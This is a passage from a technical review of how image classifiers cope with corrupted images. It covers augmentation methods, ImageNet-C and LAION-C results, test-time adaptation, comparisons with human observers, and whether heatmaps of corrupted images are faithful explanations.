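4. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered copy.

The blending matters because a long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and mixing in the original keeps it close to a real photograph. The training then rewards the network for treating all three versions alike. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its predicted probabilities for the original and the two copies, and $M$ is their average, the training loss is

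$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the second term is zero only when the three predictions agree. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every operation that resembles a test corruption, including all noise and blur and any change to contrast, brightness or sharpness. In their own tests, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and also reduced its clean error. The starting mCE differs from the usual 76.7%, but the 12-point drop is close to the 11 points in the 2020 comparison. Adding stylised images lowered the mCE to 64.9%, which matches the average of the 15 separate scores, although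 the figure in the paper's text is 64.1%.

To find out which part of AugMix reduces error most, they tested it with parts removed on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with very small images and ten classes. Standard training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains alone cut it to 17.0%, adding the agreement term cut it to 14.7%, and the full method reached 11.2%. The variety from random chains therefore accounted for well over half of the gain. On ImageNet-C, a similar random scheme lowered the mCE only from 80.6% to 76.1%, little more than a third of AugMix's gain, so blending and agreement seem to matter more for full-size photographs.

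Another experiment on small images suggests why networks improve. Hendrycks and colleagues added regular wave patterns to the pictures, one pattern at a time, from broad bands to fine stripes. The ordinary network handled broad bands, but its error rose above 80% on fine stripes. The AugMix network did much better on medium and fine patterns. Ordinary training apparently makes a network depend on fine detail, which noise disturbs.

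**DeepAugment**, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, produces distortions that nobody designed by hand. It passes each training photograph through a network that normally outputs a near-copy of its input, but zeroes, flips or negates some of the network's weights and internal signals along the way. The resulting image still shows the object, but with odd colours, smears or patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, one built for image compression and one for sharpening low-resolution pictures, and trained on both distorted sets together with the clean images.

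ResNet-50's mCE fell to 60.4%, and its error fell on all 15 corruptions. The evidence is mixed on whether the distortions helped because they resemble the test corruptions. The sharpening network alone cut the corruption error for pixelation from 77% to 46%, which could reflect such a resemblance, but the compression network alone brought no gain on JPEG compression.

DeepAugment does better on noise and pixelation, while AugMix does better on motion blur, zoom blur and contrast. Using both lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error to 53.6%, which corresponds to a plain error rate of about 42%, down from 61%. Glass blur remained the hardest corruption, with about 53% of images misclassified.

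### Larger networks and more data

Larger networks handle corruptions better even without special training. In a separate set of runs, *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports an mCE of 80.6% for ResNet-50, 74.0% for ResNet-152 and 68.5% for a ResNet with 500 layers. With ten times as many layers, the largest network did about as well as a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix.

The size of the gain also depends on which trained copy of a model researchers test. The ResNeXt-101 in the 2020 table has an mCE of 66.7%, while the 2019 copy has an mCE of 62.2% and a slightly higher clean error.

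More data should help because a billion photographs from the internet include many that are dark, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram pictures, with their hashtags as labels, lowered its mCE from 66.7% to 51.7%. The same network trained only on ImageNet, with DeepAugment and AugMix, reached 44.5%. The Instagram version was better on clean images, fog and brightness, while the altered training images helped more with noise and blur. Such a large collection also makes it hard to know whether a test corruption is new to the network, as the benchmark intends.

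### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The largest models now do far better than any of these networks. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and lets them exchange information, with about 7 billion parameters. It learned from images without labels. To compare it with other large models, the paper kept each model fixed and trained only a single linear layer on top to predict the ImageNet classes:

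| Model | Trained on | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images alone | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | images with text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | images with text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | images alone | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | images with text | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | images alone | 84.8 | 40.0 |

DINOv3 misclassifies roughly 15% of the corrupted images if the last column of the results table is an mCE, or nearly 20% if it is a plain error rate. The table does not specify which it is, but either figure is a large improvement on ResNet-50's 61%.

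Comparing models within the table is safer, because they all went through the same procedure. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to performance on corrupted images. DINOv3 and EVA-CLIP are half a point apart on clean images and more than 13 points apart on corrupted ones. Size doesn't explain the difference, since EVA-CLIP is the larger model, with 18 billion parameters. Training without labels doesn't explain it either, since Web-DINO and Franca were also trained that way. The table can't separate the effects of training data, method and size.

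These models also take inputs 448 or 512 pixels wide, compared with the usual 224 for ResNet-50. The larger inputs may explain part of the models' advantage over the 2019 networks.

Some papers from 2026 use "mCE" for quantities that aren't on the same scale as the original. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses it for an average over four corrupted test sets with 100 ImageNet classes. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) computes it over 49 corruptions for models that answer questions about pictures, with a reference model other than AlexNet. Others don't use mCE. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of ways to make small transformers more efficient, reports plain accuracy on 5,000 images at severity 5. On a related set of 12 corruptions, many of which take the depth of the scene into account, its two models average only 41% to 43%. The high scores come from very large models, but phones and cheap cameras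 may well run small ones.

CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions, can classify images without further training. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three of them in six fields, with corruptions chosen for each field. The original CLIP had the lowest mCE in all six. SigLIP lost less relative to its clean results on medical images and factory inspection, while slight noise reduced the third model, ALIGN, almost to chance accuracy at recognising people. Tu and colleagues ran a larger test of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises their results as showing that sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image network.

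Distortion can still be a problem despite high ImageNet-C scores. On *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test set, a model with 89.8% clean accuracy gets 67.5%.

### Training that imitates infant vision

Newborns see a blurred, pale and low-contrast world, and their sight sharpens over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network benefits from the same start. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to process the training images, so that images early in training look as they would to an infant and later ones as they would to an adult. In their main version, each pass through the training data represents two months of life.

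Three things change with the simulated age $t$. The blur decreases, the colour increases, and the network sees more of the faint contrasts. For the last of these, the program splits each image into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much the program removes at first and how quickly that amount decreases. At full adult sensitivity, $C_t$ is 1 and the threshold is zero, so the program removes nothing.

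Lu and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained this way with an ordinary one on 16 kinds of degradation at five severities. At high severities, the network trained this way was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one for noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate for faults in image quality such as pixelation. On increasingly blurred pictures of objects and faces, its accuracy roughly followed that of 20 human participants, while the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply.

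The degradations overlap with ImageNet-C's but include others, such as drizzle and missing pixels, and the results are reported as accuracies, so they can't be ranked against those of AugMix or DeepAugment. Some of the gain is unsurprising because the network was trained on months of simulated blur before being tested on blur. The noise and weather results are better evidence, since the training images contained neither.

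In further runs that applied one change at a time, reduced contrast sensitivity helped against most kinds of degradation, which suggests it was the main cause of the improvement. Blur and colour changes alone helped with some blurs and with JPEG compression but did little against noise or weather. Reducing contrast sensitivity probably helps because it removes faint patterns, which stops the network from relying on details that noise would later obscure.

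The training also made the network rely more on shape. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape in 34% of the cases where it chose one of the two. The balanced version of the new training raised this to 83% but lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Training on the same images in shuffled order produced a weaker preference for shape, so the order of the images contributes to that preference. Lu and colleagues did not report the same comparison for degraded images, so the benefit there might come from the altered images alone.

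They also made Grad-CAM heatmaps for these mixed pictures. The new network's maps covered more of the object's shape, while the ordinary network's maps highlighted small patches or scattered background. This agrees with the measured choices, but the pictures were uncorrupted and nobody separately tested whether the maps were faithful.

### When confidence and correctness separate

Error rates measure only whether a classifier's answer is right, but corruption can also make the probability it gives misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this in the AugMix paper as calibration error, the typical gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. For four networks with standard training, calibration error averaged 5.7% on small clean images and 23.0% on corrupted ones. Training with AugMix reduced these averages to 3.6% and 8.5%, though calibration was still worse on corrupted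 images than on clean ones.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, examined individual answers more closely. They tested 13 vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, on 849 multiple-choice questions. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities to each picture and kept the question and options the same.

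For each answer they compared the model's confidence in its chosen option, $\max_k p_k$, with whether that option was right:

$$\mathcal{C} = \big|\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer correct}\} - \max_k p_k\,\big|$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a low score means that confidence and correctness agree. A correct answer with 90% confidence scores 0.1. If fog lowers the confidence to 60% without changing the answer, the score rises to 0.4 but accuracy stays the same.

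Of the answers that were correct on the clean picture, 77% stayed correct after corruption. For these, $\mathcal{C}$ rose by 0.019 on average, so confidence fell by about two percentage points. This average drop is small, but confidence may have fallen sharply on some pictures.

The other 23% became wrong, and for these $\mathcal{C}$ rose by 0.679. Since confidence in the original answer can't exceed 100%, average confidence in the new, wrong answers must have been at least 68%. A user who relied on low confidence to detect errors would often have missed them.

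Corruption also turned 10% of the wrong answers into correct ones. These corrections can offset losses in overall accuracy, and mild corruption sometimes raised a model's accuracy while making its confidence less reliable. Sui and colleagues interpret most of these corrections as instability. The retention rate, the share of corrupted pictures on which a model keeps its original answer, reflects changes in both directions and ranged from 71% to 80%.

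These rates don't apply to ordinary pictures, because Sui and colleagues chose questions on which three small models changed their answers under corruption, which makes failures more common than usual. The probabilities are also rescaled scores for the available options, so they are more suitable for comparing a model with itself than for comparing two models.

Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from a class score. That score can change even when the predicted class stays the same, so the heatmap may rightly change too.

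## Does a good ImageNet-C score predict robustness outside the benchmark?

A good ImageNet-C score only partly predicts robustness outside the benchmark. Networks that do well on ImageNet-C usually also do better on real blurry photographs and on pictures with unusual textures, but the advantage can shrink or disappear when the images change in other ways. Three of the main objections to the benchmark are about good scores overstating robustness, and a fourth is that a poor score can understate it.

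### Training images that resemble the test

The benchmark's rules discourage training on the test corruptions, but a network can still be trained on very similar ones. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with very small images in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks, each on one type of altered picture other than motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. The networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifted pictures, did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, as AugMix does, and overlaid shifted copies look like blur.

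To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe an alteration $t$ by its average effect inside an ordinary network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean image and $\hat f(x)$ is the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer. Two alterations count as similar if they shift these activations in similar directions by similar amounts, even if they change the pixels differently.

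A training scheme produces many different alterations, and the minimal sample distance uses only the one closest to the test corruption:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

$A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the training scheme, and the average is over random versions of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues use the minimum because a few similar training examples are enough to keep a network's error on a corruption low. When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

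They then tested all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, schemes with a smaller distance tended to give a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The measure failed on brightness, but it revealed similarities that a list of forbidden corruptions would not cover. For example, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, was close to glass blur, probably because glass blur shuffles pixels.

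If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They include checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, bright sparkles and concentric waves. The strengths were set to make the new collection, ImageNet-C-bar, about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50. The last column of this table gives the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remained on the new corruptions:

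| ResNet-50 training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| ANT (learned noise) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but outside the benchmark AugMix kept more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth.

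Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that did not get their robustness mainly from altered training images. These networks' errors on the two sets of corruptions differed by at most 3.4 points, with no consistent direction, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

The best reply to the objection is that, in the same table, methods that alter images in many different ways kept over half of their gains. But ten corruptions are a small sample. Without the checkerboards and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The benchmark's own validation corruptions are too similar to the test ones for this purpose. The objection still matters in 2026, when *Suppress and Diversify* describes altering training images as a dominant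 approach to corruption robustness.

### Synthetic damage and naturally different photographs

Software generates all the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Photographs also differ naturally, for example because they come from a new camera or another country, or were collected in a different way. Rohan Taori and colleagues used 204 ImageNet models to examine whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to these natural differences (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*).

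To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 models with standard training, which predicts accuracy on a new test set from accuracy on the original one. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

For example, if models with 80% accuracy on the original set typically get 68% on the new one, a model that gets 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

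ImageNetV2 is a test set of new photographs gathered by imitating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ($r = 0.24$), accounting for about 6% of the variation between models. Training on far more data was the only approach that helped on several natural test sets, but it did not always work. A network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

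Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Their ImageNet-R dataset contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroideries. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. AugMix lowered the error to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. On ordinary photographs of the same classes, the error stayed at about 8%, so better general accuracy can't explain the improvement. Speckle noise lowered the error on ImageNet-R only to 62.1%.

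"The Many Faces of Robustness" reports tests on 1,000 real blurry photos collected from Flickr. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photos, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error. This is the most direct evidence that the benchmark can predict performance on real corruption, although the set is small and covers only blur.

Results were worse for other kinds of change. A network trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27.2% of new pictures from the same region and 56.7% of pictures from France. AugMix lowered the French error to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On clothing photographs with different viewpoints, zoom and occlusion, the methods helped about as much as they did on pictures like those in training.

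The two teams' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Taori and colleagues also tested DeepAugment combined with AugMix on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the natural change looks like the synthetic one. They did not test this on natural photographs, but it fits the results. Blurry pictures resemble a corruption in ImageNet-C, and paintings change texture, as several of the training methods do. French shopfronts differ in architecture, which noise and blur do not imitate.

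### Adapting to repeated corruption

ImageNet-C normally treats each image as if the network had never seen that kind of damage. This test is too strict for many cameras, because a scratched lens affects every picture and fog can last for hours. A network could use the first few images to adjust to the rest, even without labels.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested a simple way to adapt networks to corrupted images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put the values in each feature map on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In normal use, these layers use means and variances stored during training. Corruption changes the range of the values, so the stored statistics no longer fit and later layers receive input on the wrong scale.

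Schneider and colleagues estimated new statistics from $n$ corrupted images and mixed them with the stored ones, giving the new ones a weight of $w = n/(N+n)$:

$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2$$

The subscript $s$ marks the stored statistics and $t$ those of the corrupted images. $N$ determines how much the stored values count. With $N = 16$ and a single corrupted image, the new estimate gets a weight of only 1/17, yet this lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%. No weights changed and no labels were needed. More images helped further:

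| Network | mCE without adaptation (%) | With 8 images | With at least 4,096 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Adapting on 32 to 64 images gave most of the possible gain. With full adaptation, an ordinary ResNet-50 nearly matched an unadapted one trained with DeepAugment (60.4%). Adaptation also changed the ranking of the methods. ANT beats AugMix on the standard test, but AugMix is better after adaptation on only eight images. Choosing a network by its standard score can therefore lead to the wrong choice for a camera with a constant fault.

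These results also suggest that corruption causes errors even when the network still detects useful features in the image, since new means and variances restore much of the accuracy. The same adjustment lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 59.9% but brought no improvement on ImageNetV2, which is further evidence that these two test sets pose different problems.

The method needs images that have the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities, it barely reduced ResNet-50's error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method also didn't improve a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures, and it made a larger version slightly worse.

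More elaborate methods can fail badly when the images include unknown classes. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) tested a vision transformer on ImageNet-C images at severity 5. Without adaptation, it classified 49.8% correctly. Tent, which adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident, raised this to 58.1%. But when half of the incoming images showed objects from unknown classes, Tent's average accuracy on the known classes fell to 22.4%, far below that of the unadapted model. Their own method reached 61.5% under the same conditions.

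*WISE-ATTA* (2026), another paper on adaptation, describes testing at severity 5 as standard practice. Results at severity 5 are not directly comparable with an mCE, which averages over all five severities.

### LAION-C and models trained on the web

Web images used to train models probably already include corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C* (2025), Fanfei Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and easily found images resembling all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. A high score may therefore reflect training on similar corruptions as well as an ability to handle new ones.

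Li and colleagues built LAION-C as a replacement, with six artificial distortions at five strengths:

- **Mosaic** divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour. The grid grows from 4 by 4 tiles to 28 by 28.
- **Glitched** shifts random regions sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture with short, roughly vertical strokes of colour.
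- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** adds 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares alternately brighter and darker.

They started with a larger pool of distortions, but models handled the simpler ones well in early tests. They kept distortions that should be rare even on the web and that disrupt cues such as texture, colour or edges. They set the strengths so that either people or a vision transformer could only guess at the highest level. The final set has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing gives about 6% accuracy.

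Li and colleagues checked whether the distortions are unusual by measuring the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when two image collections have less similar features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite the models' lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the distortions partly for their difficulty.

The distorted pictures still contain usable information. A large transformer's accuracy on the vertical-lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6% after it trained on other photographs with the same distortions. Because training on the test distortions can raise scores this much, Li and colleagues advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis.

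### People against models

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. They also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds apiece, with two seconds after each to choose one of 16 classes. The warm-up used different distortions, and students could earn a bonus for high accuracy.

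The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths:

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best people | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
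| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The large vision transformers EVA-G and EVA02-L both beat the best people by more than 11 points overall. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the column for the best people combines different students' top results.

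The models' lead over people comes almost entirely from the checkerboard, shape and sticker distortions, on which the best people averaged 46.5% and EVA02-L averaged 70.2%. They were practically tied on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched pictures, where the best people averaged 64.0% and EVA02-L 63.3%.

Better accuracy on those three distortions doesn't necessarily mean better recognition of the object. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object and geometric shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues suspect the models use what remains of the background. Many of the models had also trained on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, while the students had only a short practice session.

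Li and colleagues also examined whether people and models failed on the same pictures. Error consistency compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 70%, their consistency $\kappa$ is 0.375. The models' consistency with people stayed below about 0.45, where 1 would mean failing on exactly the same pictures. The best models match or beat people on this test but make different mistakes.

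In 2026, Yang and colleagues used LAION-C to test adaptation. Their ImageNet-trained transformer reached only 16.2% accuracy at medium corruption strength. Their adaptation method raised this to 26.3%, while Tent reduced it to 0.84%. They appear to have used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table.

Familiar corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C can still expose a model's weaknesses, even if good results on them no longer prove that it is robust to unfamiliar ones. *VLM-RobustBench* found in 2026 that even mild glass blur lowered accuracy by about eight points on average in models that answer questions about pictures. Stretching, resampling and similar changes caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Elastic transformation, one of ImageNet-C's original corruptions, was among the most harmful.

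### What an ImageNet-C score is still good for

The score is most informative for networks trained on the same known images, if training didn't include alterations that closely resemble the test corruptions. A difference between two such networks can show the effect of their design or training method. For web-trained models, the score is a rougher guide. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 40 models on ImageNet-C and LAION-C and found a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.66. Ignoring ties, about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both tests, probably in part because models with higher general accuracy tend to do better on both.

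The results on individual corruptions are more useful than the mCE for choosing a network. Someone with a shaky camera, for example, should look at the motion blur results, check them on real pictures from that camera, and test the network with adaptation if the blur is likely to persist.

ImageNet-C also provides a clean original for every corrupted picture, along with the type and severity of the corruption. Researchers can therefore compare a model's heatmaps for the same picture before and after corruption, which is useful even if the model saw similar corruption in training.

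## What would count as a valid heatmap of a corrupted image?

A heatmap of a corrupted image is a valid explanation if it correctly shows what the model used to classify that image. It need not resemble the heatmap of the clean original, because corruption can change what the model uses. Many studies nevertheless treat the clean heatmap as the correct one, which suits some purposes but doesn't test whether the corrupted image's heatmap shows what the model used.

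### Four properties and one photograph

Take a sharp photograph of a dog on grass. A classifier labels it "dog", and the heatmap highlights the animal. Someone blurs the photograph and makes a second heatmap, which could be good or bad in four ways:

- Stability: the second heatmap resembles the first.
- Faithfulness: it highlights what the model used for its answer on the blurred image.
- Plausibility: it highlights what people consider important, in this case the dog.
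- Responsiveness: it changes if the model's answer changes. A single photograph can't establish this, since the property concerns how reliably a method's heatmaps change over many images.

A made-up example with simple numbers shows how these can conflict. Suppose the model adds up evidence from the animal and from the grass, and chooses between "dog" and "sheep":

| Photograph | Evidence for "dog" from the animal | Evidence for "dog" from the grass | Total for "dog" | Total for "sheep" |
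|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 8 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Blurred | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The model still classifies the blurred image as "dog", by a score of 3 to 2.5. But the grass now supplies two thirds of the evidence for that answer, up from one fifth, so a faithful heatmap must move to the grass. A heatmap that stayed on the animal would be wrong, even though it would be stable and plausible. The blur could cause this shift just by weakening the evidence from the animal, without strengthening the evidence from the grass.

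*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility and without human judgement. People can't tell by looking whether a heatmap is faithful, because they would need to already understand how the model reached its answer, and then they wouldn't need the heatmap.

Training can improve a model's heatmaps much more than its behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues that often went with the correct label. In some versions the cue was the background itself, much like grass behind a dog. They then trained networks to produce heatmaps that concentrated on the clothing. This raised the average share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but when the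 cues stopped predicting the label, average accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed improved it by up to 4.8 points.

### Prediction kept or changed, heatmap kept or changed

The blurred photograph can produce four combinations of prediction and heatmap, and each has at least two explanations:

| Prediction | Heatmap | If the heatmap is faithful | If it is not |
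|---|---|---|---|
| Still "dog" | Still on the dog | The model still relies on the dog | The model has switched to the grass and the heatmap misses it |
| Still "dog" | Moves to the grass | The model now relies on the grass | The model still relies on the dog, but blur has disturbed the attribution method |
| Now "sheep" | Still on the dog | The model uses the same animal but misreads it | The model relies on the grass, and the method highlights the animal anyway |
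| Now "sheep" | Moves to the grass | The wrong answer rests on the grass | The wrong answer rests on the blurred animal |

If the prediction and the heatmap both stay the same after corruption, the result is reassuring only if other evidence shows that the method can detect a change in the model. If the prediction changes and the heatmap doesn't, one such case proves little, because a blurred dog may well look like a sheep, and the same region of the image could support either label. A method whose heatmaps hardly ever change with the prediction is more suspicious. If both change, the method has at least responded to something, but the new heatmap could still be wrong.

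Most of the disagreement is about the second row, where the heatmap changes but the model's answer doesn't. Stability tests usually count this against the attribution method. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to the "prediction assumption" that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They describe it as an assumption behind common practice and do not defend it.

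*ExSum* (2022) gives a counterexample. A decision tree first checks whether a number is above or below a threshold, then uses different features in each branch. Two inputs with the values 2.99 and 3.01 are nearly identical but can end up in different branches. A correct explanation must then differ between them, even if both branches lead to the same answer. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) argues more generally that if a model's behaviour changes quickly from one input to the next, a faithful explanation may need to do so too.

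Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that this happens in a trained network. Their model first picked about 20% of the words in a sentence, then classified the sentence as positive or negative from those words alone, so the researchers didn't need an attribution method to see which words it used. They searched for small rewordings that kept the meaning and the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. After they replaced about 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which the model picked none of the words it had picked in the original.

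This shows that a model can give the same answer based on entirely different evidence, but not how often blur causes this. Ju and colleagues used text and looked for the worst rewording of each sentence. Their task also had only two possible answers, so a model guessing at random would repeat its answer half the time. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a repeated answer there is better evidence that the model's reasoning has stayed similar.

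In some image cases, the method also seems the more likely cause of a changed heatmap. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for a tiny change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter its gradient heatmap as much as possible. The two pictures were almost indistinguishable, and the network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, yet the heatmaps were very different. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to very small changes in the input, and this sensitivity can vary sharply even where the output barely changes.

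### The case for the clean heatmap

Tětková and Hansen (2023) make the plainest case for the clean heatmap in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*. They argue that if a change to an image leaves its class the same, the explanation should give importance to the same part of the object, and that people lose trust in a method that does not. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) adopts the same standard for changes in brightness, hue and saturation.

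The argument has three steps:

1. Blur doesn't change the correct label. The picture still shows a dog.
2. The evidence for that label is in the same place as before, namely where the dog is.
3. The heatmap should therefore stay where it was.

The second step is true of the image, since a person showing that the picture contains a dog would point to the same spot. But a heatmap is supposed to describe the model, and the model may no longer be able to use the evidence there. The conclusion follows only if the model relies on the same evidence before and after the blur. A study of corrupted images can't assume this, because corruption might change which evidence the model uses.

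The argument also depends on the clean heatmap being correct. Zhang and colleagues, who train networks to reproduce clean heatmaps on blurred images, state this as an assumption and recommend that people check it. But people can only check whether the heatmap is plausible. For the husky classifier that had learned to detect snow, a faithful clean heatmap would highlight the snow, and a reviewer would be wrong to reject it.

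Zhang and colleagues concede the main objection. They write that an ordinary network's heatmaps for degraded images "truly reflect the model reasoning", even when the highlighted region is the wrong one. Their defence is practical. Someone who has to verify the label "fish" on a blurred photograph needs to know where the fish is, and a heatmap on the man holding it could lead them to reject a correct label. (What Zhang and colleagues call "faithfulness" is similarity to the clean heatmap, which is stability in the terms used here.)

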